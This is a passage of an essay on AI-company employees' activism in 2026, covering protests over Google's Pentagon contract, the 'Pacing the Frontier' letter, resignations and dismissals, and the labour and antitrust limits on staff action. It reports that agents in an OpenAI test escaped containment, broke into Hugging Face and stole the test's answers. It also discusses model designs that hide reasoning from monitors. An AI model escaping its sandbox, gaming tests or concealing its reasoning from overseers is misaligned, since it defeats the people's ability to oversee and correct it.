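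A colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons later put her in touch with the union organisers, and she stayed for another year to help them. In February 2026 she helped organise a demonstration outside the office. After the Pentagon contract became public in April, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working, which she called a personal sick-out. By October she had concluded that petitions were not enough, and said "We should have gone on strike this year."

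The petitions do support the first half of her conclusion, since Google signed the contract despite the April letter. The resignations of Turner, Kirsch and Liguori over a five-month period were no more effective, as Google announced no change to its military contracts. Liguori's sick-out had even less chance of success, because the Pentagon did not depend on her work on power grids.

It is harder to say whether a strike would have succeeded. Liguori told Steinhorn that systems such as Gemini need continuous maintenance and that their makers cannot withstand strikes, but that the staff were not close to one. A research strike would slow work on the next version of Gemini, but the Pentagon could keep running the version it already has on its own secure network. The workers at East Kilbride, by contrast, had the engines they refused to repair inside their factory.

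The loss to Google might also be small. If the London office contributes a fifth of the progress on Gemini, and a quarter of its staff, of average productivity, strike for two months, Gemini would fall about three days behind. The delay would be far longer if the strikers included the only people who could run an essential part of the training. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind worries about losing staff and hasn't laid anyone off in years, which suggests that many of them are hard to replace. Other Google employees told Nolan that cost-cutting and layoffs across the industry had weakened their bargaining power. Both could be true, since a company can be short of leading AI researchers but have plenty of applicants for other engineering jobs.

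British law would also limit a strike. It protects strikers only if the dispute with their employer is mainly about matters such as pay, conditions or how work is shared out. A strike to stop sales to a foreign army might not qualify, but one for the right to refuse particular tasks would have a better chance.

Liguori would also have had to persuade colleagues who disagree with her. She told The Intercept that people at DeepMind broadly supported Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but were much more divided over military use in general. Many colleagues accept that the West must defend itself against Russia and China. An engineer who holds that view might strike for enforceable limits in the contract but not for an end to all work for the US military. The union's first demand is therefore probably the worst one to strike over, and its third and fourth would appeal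 to more people.

Google says it reviews public-sector contracts against its policies and AI principles, which include human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. It also says staff have dedicated channels for raising concerns and its policies forbid retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind employees resign over Pentagon AI deals, citing ethical concerns*. Liguori called Google complicit in genocide in Gaza. Israel rejects the accusation of genocide, and Google denies that its technology is being used to harm civilians. Liguori said she knew "for sure" that Gemini had been used in war, but that staff had no exact list of its uses. They lack this information partly because of the secrecy they object to, but not having it makes it harder to convince undecided colleagues.

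Her resignation did help to change a clause in some DeepMind contracts in Britain that banned employees from criticising Google for the rest of their lives. Kirsch had raised the clause in a formal complaint in September, but nothing happened. After she and Kirsch made it public on 21 October, dozens of staff discussed it on an internal messaging platform. Nine days later an executive said Google would not enforce the clause against people who left, and on 3 November the company said it had removed the lifelong part from new contracts, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports. Existing contracts stayed as they were, but by December Google was looking at amending them too, according to Steinhorn.

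Google could give up the embarrassing term without losing much, as OpenAI could with its exit agreements in 2024. The next employee who leaves can speak more safely, but the change does not affect what Google builds or sells.

### Employees as actors in international politics

Sydney Reis had argued in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that researchers and engineers at AI companies should count as actors in international politics. Reis reasons that regulation alone is unlikely to prevent harm, because governments often have more to gain by relying on powerful companies than by restraining them, and that the people who build the systems may be able to do some of what governments will not. Reis proposes working with these workers to design tools and practices that help them reflect on the political effects of their work and, if they choose, resist.

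The Pentagon's behaviour fits the first part of this argument. It did not try to make AI companies more careful, and it punished the one that insisted on limits. The events give less support to the idea that employees can do so instead. Reis cites the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that people have power when they influence others more than others influence them. By that standard, the Google signers had little power, because the Pentagon got its contract and they got no concession on it. Anthropic's researchers have a better claim to power, since they apparently made it harder for their company to reach an agreement with the government, but their chief executive had refused first.

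Reis's remedy also seems to address the wrong problem. The DeepMind organisers had already thought hard about the politics of their work, and Turner had written 25 pages about it. They lacked a way to make signing the contract worse for Google than refusing it. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff had always exerted leverage by pointing out a problem and making a controversial project more trouble than it was worth. Hundreds of signatures did not have that effect on the Pentagon contract, and nobody at Google has yet tested whether a research strike would.

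## The 2026 campaign by AI staff to slow frontier development

While Google's staff were opposing military contracts, employees of several rival AI companies began a joint campaign about the speed of AI development. They published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed a security breach. AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and stole the answers, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

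### What the letter asked for

The signers warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They wrote that competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on technical methods and forms of governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated.

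The letter's signers wanted a way to slow development, but did not ask anyone to use it yet. Some journalists missed the difference. ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a republished CNN story, reported that the signers had urged the government to slow AI down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. A few clearly wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

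The blogger thezvi argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter's wording helped hold this mixed group together. The letter avoided terms such as "pause" and did not spell out the worst dangers, so people could sign it whether they thought a slowdown was urgent or only wanted to be ready for one. The wording also made the letter easy for employers to accept, because it required nothing of them.

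*AI company employees petition US government for regulation* (Washenko, 2026) reported about 1,000 signatures on the petition's first day. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (Metz and Ghaffary) gave a higher figure that same day, and by the next day there were 1,224. After weeks of publicity, the total had passed 1,300 by 9 September. Roughly nine in ten signatures came by the second day, probably because employees had been circulating the petition privately beforehand.

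Andrew Trask, whom thezvi quotes, compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| All three | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

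The overall share of staff who signed is close to the share of Alphabet's staff who signed the Maven letter in 2018, but this list contained far more senior people. Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety, Anca Dragan, also signed. No staff from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

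Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, while Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

Signing therefore seems to have carried very little risk for most people. An engineer at Anthropic was adding her name to a letter her chief executive had also signed. In 2024, by contrast, all four current OpenAI employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously. A low-risk signature is weak evidence of what somebody would sacrifice. The list would look the same whether only 100 or all of Anthropic's 546 signers would ever stop work over this issue. About nine in ten of the company's employees had not signed by that evening. Some may have disagreed, and others may not have seen the letter.

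### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic early in the week of 7 September, after three years of pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on social media that the companies were "gambling with our lives". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood this but believed they must win the race because no rival would be as careful (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

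People viewed the post more than 170 million times, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Other researchers had left with similar warnings but attracted much less notice. For example, William Saunders explained his departure from OpenAI to a Senate committee in 2024, and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Coxon's timing was better, since the post came right after a summer of news about AI agents that their makers couldn't control.

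Coxon also had support from people who still worked at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, confirmed publicly that staff believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. Samuel Marks, who heads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees worried more. In a private group chat, one colleague said of Coxon's comments, "It's what we've all been saying" (New York Times report, republished in The Irish Times). This is close to what Kuran's theory of hidden opinions predicts.

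The reporters spoke to a dozen employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google. Six said AI workers were now urging top executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. A new group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, offered to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged people who stayed in their jobs to ask how they could use their leverage. The group could in principle organise the kind of conditional pledge described earlier, though its announced aims were more modest.

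Coxon's resignation put pressure on Anthropic mainly because it attracted attention and because colleagues who had strong reasons to defend the company agreed with him.

### What the companies promised in September

That week, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", calling for slower improvement in what AI models can do. He added that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous*, 2026). Altman and Musk quickly agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported him.

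The companies could easily promise to slow down if others did, because nobody had agreed on how much or for how long. They also feared that an agreement between them might break antitrust law. Amodei made a more concrete commitment to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with the kind of access employees have, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Both companies did at least part of this. In October Anthropic announced that METR staff would have "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, although its employees were not to share model architectures with them. OpenAI ran a pilot in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, examined how well its safety systems worked. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats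 that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. There is no sign of a similar arrangement at Google or xAI. The evaluators can give outsiders more information than they would get from company press releases, but they cannot stop a training run.

OpenAI researchers and other employees also told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers in several states. It backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

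An OpenAI spokesperson told Curi that the company's policies ultimately depended on what it saw in its own technology. Employees may exaggerate their influence and a company may play it down, but people outside the company gave the employees' version some support. One OpenAI investor said that chief executives must embrace regulation to keep top researchers, and a source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company.

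The donation is the clearer case, because researchers had criticised the group that was due to receive the money. It was also a cheap concession, since Brockman kept his $25 million. The bills could matter more, but a company that endorses a bill at the last moment may have concluded that it will pass anyway.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026), the company accused them of sharing secrets with an outside AI safety organisation.

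The three had been trying to influence how AI companies design their models. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. That summer, staff at several companies discussed efforts to develop models that could reason for longer while writing down less. In August Balesni and some colleagues proposed that companies agree not to use designs that would hide a model's reasoning from people. Unlike the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, this agreement would have restricted what OpenAI could build.

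On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made less of its thinking visible. Pachocki called the report confused, and OpenAI began an investigation into the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

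OpenAI maintains that the researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising safety concerns. It says it found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what they had described. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, gives no details of the breach. A spokeswoman said OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

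The researchers dispute this. They say they never leaked confidential information and never received a written explanation, and their letter to OpenAI's safety committees denies that they were the source of the article (Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)). Each reports a different reason for being fired:

- Korbak says managers objected to how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face breach. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, and wrote that "talking to METR was my job" (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)).
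- Balesni says managers told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He had OpenAI's permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, he says, and took out company secrets first. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI", as Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports.
- Wang says managers cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked them to remove that access almost a year earlier, had opened a sensitive message by mistake and had reported it. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

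Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast and wants more public pressure on AI companies, thinks the stated reasons for the dismissals were probably pretexts. Outsiders can't tell whether he is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. The company may have had good grounds and still have frightened other staff. Korbak says his former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If he is right, the new evaluators would be less useful, because they depend on employees being willing to talk to them.

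### Whether development slowed

Development did not obviously slow between July and November. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training while they investigated what their models had done in cybersecurity tests. But on 28 August OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. METR estimated that, for much of this period, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025.

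In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei announced the most definite delay. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. *‘Beyond our control’*, in The Business Times, reports that he called this very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

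UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued during the delay and would make up for some of it. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic could stop completely for six weeks, work for another six, and still get as far as it would have in twelve weeks at its old speed. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' abilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 others. If that comes to 150 people, it is under 3 per cent of Anthropic's staff by Trask's count, but probably a much larger share of the engineers who build its models.

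Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each later model, Anthropic will not use it for research that makes AI more capable. He asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days throughout the industry, and to let the government halt the development of dangerous models.

Altman and Brockman replied a few hours later with a proposal to limit how far AI can surpass people. Companies would have to prove they had dealt with the risks of one level of capability before moving to the next. Their essay did not explain what role governments would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Pachocki had made a similar proposal on 22 November, based partly on a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that laboratories calculate this measure differently, which would make the limits hard to compare.

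The government had acted on little of the July letter. AI safety was on the agenda for Donald Trump's meeting with Chinese leaders in September, but Understanding AI judged beforehand that the two sides were not close to a deal. American AI executives also promised the White House that they would police themselves, which fell far short of an international effort to pace development.

Some employees were now asking for more than the letter had. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees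 said their executives were out of touch with how serious the risks were.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model inside the company "doesn't make it safe". This is a problem for employees whose main demand is to block public releases, because Anthropic's models already do much of its research and an unreleased model could escape during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

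### What moved the companies

Curi writes that some researchers had become almost as influential as Altman and Amodei in setting the terms of the debate over AI safety and regulation. She also reports that executives were already adapting to public hostility and safety incidents, and wanted to shape regulation they now saw as inevitable. Both accounts are plausible, but the case for staff influence is stronger for some decisions than for others.

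The letter is unlikely to have caused OpenAI's first pause in training. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced the pause, and that the breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". The day after the letter appeared, thezvi was already discussing the pause.

Anthropic's leaders already wanted the option of slowing down. On 4 June, almost eight weeks before the staff letter, the company called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. As with the Pentagon contract, employees were urging a course Amodei already favoured, and may mainly have made it harder for him to back down. The six-week delay cannot have been a response to Mills's article, because Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned delays to pretraining in that article.

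Comparing the companies gives limited evidence of whether staff influenced them. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay even though no xAI staff were on the July list, so an executive's endorsement is poor evidence of pressure from employees. Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies that took concrete steps, also had the most signers. This could reflect staff influence, but Anthropic may have acted because its leaders had long been unusually worried about AI, and OpenAI because it was responsible for the breach.

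Plans to sell shares could have pushed the companies to speed up or slow down. A company about to go public wants impressive new models to show investors, but another breach could ruin the sale. Anthropic's prospectus listed "existential risks to humanity" among its risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November and announced the delay eleven days later. Its shares rose by more than 10 per cent that day, so investors did not seem to object, though they may have been reacting to other news.

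Political pressure was growing at the same time. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, accusing it of knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. The Democrats' victories in that month's midterm elections also made safety laws more likely.

Anthropic's draft AI bill shows how hard it is to separate the effects of these pressures. The draft, which leaked in October, would have let the federal government stop a company from training a model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded a court in Washington that the danger was imminent. Any order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have stopped states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to object, and after widespread criticism one of the company's lobbyists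 promised to revise the bill. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that federal rules should be a minimum that states could exceed. Employees may have contributed to that change, but public criticism and the election results could be enough to explain it.

Staff had a more distinctive influence on how much outsiders knew and how seriously they took it. Korbak pressed for METR to get more access when it investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR reported in late August that the breach had been far more extensive than people realised, and Coxon later said that reading its findings was a shock. He resigned within two weeks, his colleagues backed him, and members of Congress from both parties called for investigations. After Mills's article, Representative Greg Casar said that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm (IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic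 and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*). People could dismiss executives' years of warnings about AI as marketing, but it was harder to dismiss a warning from someone who had just given up a job at Anthropic.

Nobody in this campaign is known to have organised a stoppage, so it did not test whether a few researchers with scarce skills could halt a project. Fear of more resignations like Coxon's may have swayed executives even without an explicit threat. But most of the changes were ones that executives had already said they wanted or could make easily.

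The researchers' proposal to keep models' reasoning visible would have been a bigger sacrifice for OpenAI, because it might have ruled out a more powerful design. After the dismissals, OpenAI's research leaders agreed that the whole industry should commit to keeping its models open to monitoring. Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI in November, and their first test was whether people could see and understand what a model was doing. By early December the industry had not agreed to such a commitment, and Balesni, who had argued for one inside OpenAI, no longer worked there.

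## Why concerned employees act or stay silent

Surveys give some idea of how many people in the field would do more than sign a letter like the one of July 2026. Two detailed surveys, from 2019 and 2020, asked about military work.

### What researchers say they would do

For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. They emailed 3,030 people in autumn 2019, and 524 (17 per cent) answered at least part of the survey. Thirty-one per cent said they would resign or threaten to if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 25 per cent said they would speak out in public. Among those who opposed such work, 75 per cent said they would avoid doing it themselves, and fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing.

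These answers probably overstate what people would do. The question combined resigning with threatening to resign, which is much easier. People with strong views may also have been more likely to reply. If nobody who ignored the email would resign or threaten to, the share falls from 31 to about 5 per cent. Respondents were also more likely than non-respondents to work at universities, where few people expect to be told to build a weapon.

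Google employees faced a real decision over Project Maven in 2018, and fewer than one resigned for every 200 who signed the letter against it. Maven is only a rough comparison, because it did not fire weapons and Google backed down before many employees had to decide whether to resign.

*“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) reports a survey of employees at American AI companies. Only 160 of about 4,000 people replied (4 per cent). About 38 per cent of respondents felt positive about working on AI projects for the Defense Department, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that ran the survey, later compared it with a second survey and found that most respondents in both were willing to do defence work.

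Aiken and colleagues also described a contract that the respondent's employer might bid for, and varied its purpose at random. When the project was to predict extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86 per cent were willing to work on it. When it was a headset for American soldiers, much like the one Microsoft's staff had opposed, 42 per cent were willing, but that was eight of only 19 people who saw that description. Those who objected to a project mostly said they would avoid it or tell a superior. Resigning, protesting and speaking out publicly were the least popular choices.

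People also stay silent because they often don't know what they are contributing to. Only 17 per cent of the respondents always knew who was funding their projects. Just under half thought their opinion mattered to the company's funding decisions, and 35 per cent thought it did not.

The best evidence of concern at AI companies in 2026 is what people sign and say. Some people were cautious even about the July letter, which several of the companies' most senior executives had signed. On the day it appeared, 267 of the 1,134 people on the public list had withheld their names.

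*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum proposal for a conditional pledge, suggests starting with a survey that asks staff what pledge they would accept and what prevents them from signing. The organisers would have to check that each respondent worked at an AI company without alerting the company, and the proposal's author knows of no risk-free way to verify a work email address. This is a serious obstacle because the experiments with coloured choices suggest an anonymous poll is one of the best ways to help a hidden majority act.

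### What an employee risks

Money is the most obvious cost. Companies usually release an employee's shares in stages, and anyone who leaves gives up the shares they have not yet earned. A researcher with $2 million of shares spread evenly over four years would lose $1.5 million by leaving after one year. If the company grants her more every year, she will always have unearned shares to lose. Shares that she owns but cannot sell also tie her savings to the company's success. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 may make some of its staff freer to leave once they can sell their shares.

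Secrecy agreements make it hard for employees to speak out even after they leave. In 2024 OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel former employees' shares, but ordinary confidentiality terms still cover test results, training plans and customer contracts, so critics who keep to them can describe their fears but can't disclose the evidence.

An employee who leaks that evidence may be easy to find. Scott Alexander warns that companies check how often each person opened a leaked document, since somebody agonising over whether to leak it tends to read it repeatedly. The "Right to Warn" signers thought that staff with adequate internal channels should try those before going public, but managers may also suspect whoever complained about the same problem before the leak.

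Immigration rules add to the risk for many researchers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* cites an estimate that about two thirds of the top AI talent in the United States was educated abroad. Some of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents. Those on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, have up to 60 days to find another sponsor if they lose their jobs. Under federal rules, joining a strike does not by itself end their legal status, but a dismissal still starts the 60 days.

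Employees may also stay because they think a replacement would care less about safety. This is a good reason for somebody who tests models for dangerous behaviour, but a weaker one for somebody who makes training more efficient, because her worries do little good if she does the same work as a colleague without them. The company presumably hired her because she was better than the next candidate, so her departure should slow the work at least slightly. If she thinks the company could replace her at once, she should also doubt that she has much influence by staying.

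### What American labour law protects

Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them for any reason the law does not forbid. The National Labor Relations Act forbids dismissing employees for concerted activity, which is action they take together for their "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled in favour of seven non-union machinists who had walked out of a freezing workshop in Baltimore.

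To be protected, the action has to concern the workers' interests as employees. The Supreme Court held in 1978 that this can include action on issues beyond their own workplace, such as lobbying over the minimum wage, but that some causes are too remote. A strike over the danger AI poses to everybody may well be unprotected for this reason. Employees would have a much better chance of protection if they went on strike over their company's plans to automate its researchers' jobs, even if many of them were more worried about losing control of AI.

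Some common forms of safety protest are also risky. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, warns that employees can lose its protection if they publicly disparage their employer's products without connecting the criticism to a labour dispute. An engineer who tells a reporter that her company's model is unsafe, without making that connection, could lose protection.

A company cannot dismiss people for a lawful strike over pay or conditions, but it can hire permanent replacements. The strikers then have to wait for a suitable vacancy. Employees who strike over the company's breach of labour law are entitled to their jobs back.

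Employees who refuse one task but keep doing the rest of their job have less legal protection than employees on a full strike. The labour board has long treated this as a partial strike, and an employer can generally discipline or dismiss people for it. In the earlier example, three engineers kept the cluster running but refused to adapt a model for the military. Their only protection would have been that they were hard to replace. Signatories of the forum pledge who came to work but did only safety research might lose less pay than in a walkout, but would have weaker legal protection.

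The act also excludes supervisors, meaning people who use their own judgement in exercising powers such as hiring, disciplining or directing others. The Supreme Court has excluded managers who set company policy as well. A job title doesn't determine whether someone is excluded, so a research lead who assigns work to four colleagues might or might not be protected.

| Action | Likely position under federal labour law |
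|---|---|
| Several researchers complain together about understaffing on their safety team | Protected |
| Staff strike over plans to automate their jobs | Protected from dismissal, but the company can permanently replace them |
| Staff strike only to stop a model that endangers the public | Probably unprotected |
| Staff stay at work but refuse one project | Usually unprotected |
| A research director with power over hiring joins a strike | Unprotected |

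Reporting a danger is a different kind of action, and whistleblower laws cover it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects staff whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. To be protected, they must have reasonable cause to think the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Such a risk involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage.

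A pretraining researcher such as Jacob Coxon might not qualify, because managing risk may not have been part of his job. An older California law protects employees more broadly, but only if they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. Federal law also lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. None of these laws gives AI staff a general right to disclose their concerns to the press.

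### Agreements to slow down and antitrust law

A company that slows down alone raises little antitrust concern, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. But it may fall behind them, which is why the July letter called for coordination. Section 1 of the Sherman Act restricts agreements between competitors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but automatically condemn some kinds, including agreements to limit output. A joint pause in building and releasing models could look like an agreement of that kind.

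Felstead applies this to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test and rivals pause work on similar ones. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself, moderate if each makes a separate contract with the same auditor, and high if they all sign a formal agreement. The inspections and penalties that would give companies confidence in a pause would also help prove that they had made an agreement.

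Companies that agreed with each other to pause might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not customers. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages. The simplest solution would be a law requiring companies to pause when their models reached certain capabilities, since obeying it would not be a conspiracy.

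On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot. They claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting the essay, and that slower progress makes paid subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying customers nationwide. In *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Huamani (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also cite the July staff letter as evidence that coordination began before September.

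Amodei had anticipated the legal risk and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety discussions. Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The companies had reason to be careful. In April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said that his team talked every day about the risk of unlawful collaboration in AI (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

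The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and take the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in October (Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). A judge refused to separate it in November (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The plaintiffs still have to prove that there was an agreement and that it harmed subscribers. Four executives praising the same idea may not be enough to prove an agreement, and METR's estimate that Anthropic had sped up will not help the plaintiffs.

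The staff who signed the July letter probably face little legal risk, because antitrust law generally does not apply to people who jointly ask the government for something. A letter asking rival companies to agree on a slowdown would be riskier. The suit may still discourage executives from signing another staff letter, because lawyers have used the July letter against their companies.

US antitrust law has an exemption for workers, without which a strike could be an illegal agreement to restrict the supply of labour. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that a union is exempt if it acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups". Four years later it ruled that an electricians' union in New York had lost its exemption by joining with employers to shut out the employers' competitors. The exemption is meant for disputes over matters like pay and working conditions. Courts would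 have to decide whether it covers employees of several companies who agree to keep a dangerous kind of model off the market.

### Alexander's case for organising

In November 2026 Alexander argued that worried AI staff should organise despite these limits. Two employees are enough for concerted activity, so they could start a group without a union election and call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. The group could press for outside evaluators by a fixed date, information about how much computing goes to safety, and fairer treatment of people accused of leaks. He thinks legal protection matters less in AI than in most industries, since companies would be reluctant to dismiss dozens of researchers worth tens of millions of dollars each.

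The most valuable researchers are probably hard to replace, but many of them direct other people's work, so the law may not protect them at all. The junior staff who do have legal protection are easier to replace. A group would work best with both, provided the senior members were willing to risk their own jobs if the company punished the junior ones.

An informal group would also do less for people accused of leaks than Alexander suggests. Union contracts often require an employer to show good cause for a dismissal, but he does not expect AI staff to seek the formal recognition that normally leads to such a contract. Under current labour board rules, only employees with a recognised union can insist on a representative at an interview that might lead to discipline. Belonging to a research council would not have given that right to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October. Colleagues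 could still have protested on their behalf, and OpenAI might have worried about a walkout.

Union recognition would not give staff control over the company's products either. American employers have to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not over what they make. Google made a similar argument against the DeepMind union in London.

Alexander also suggests that a staff group could help executives by making their promises more credible, because somebody inside the company would object if they broke them. This is one of his better arguments, since outsiders have little else to rely on. However, the executives would have to leave the group independent, because federal law forbids an employer to control or finance an organisation that represents staff in disputes with it.

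His boldest proposal is for staff at rival companies to make agreements that their executives cannot. Suppose OpenAI tells its researchers to build a looped transformer because Anthropic might build one first. This design could make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The OpenAI staff ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike to stop Anthropic from building one. If both groups would refuse to build it, neither company needs to fear losing to the other, though Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead.

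Alexander admits that the pact might be illegal. He thinks this would depend partly on whether it had a plausible connection to working conditions, and partly on whether it looked like a disguised deal between Altman and Amodei. He concedes that the threat of human extinction probably doesn't count as a workplace issue, because it would harm everything else as much as the workplace. He would still welcome borderline cases, because he expects the publicity to help and the penalties to be weak, and thinks the courts might take longer to rule than the companies take to build human-level AI.

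Slow courts would help an organiser with plenty of savings, but not a dismissed researcher with 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, even if she eventually won. The Sherman Act also allows private claims for triple damages. It carries criminal penalties too, though prosecutors normally reserve these for clear offences such as price-fixing. Alexander's plan is safest where the demand really is about jobs, such as limits on automating the researchers' own work. A pact to stop several companies from building the same system could achieve the most, but is also the least safe use of the plan.

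### Whether to quit or stay

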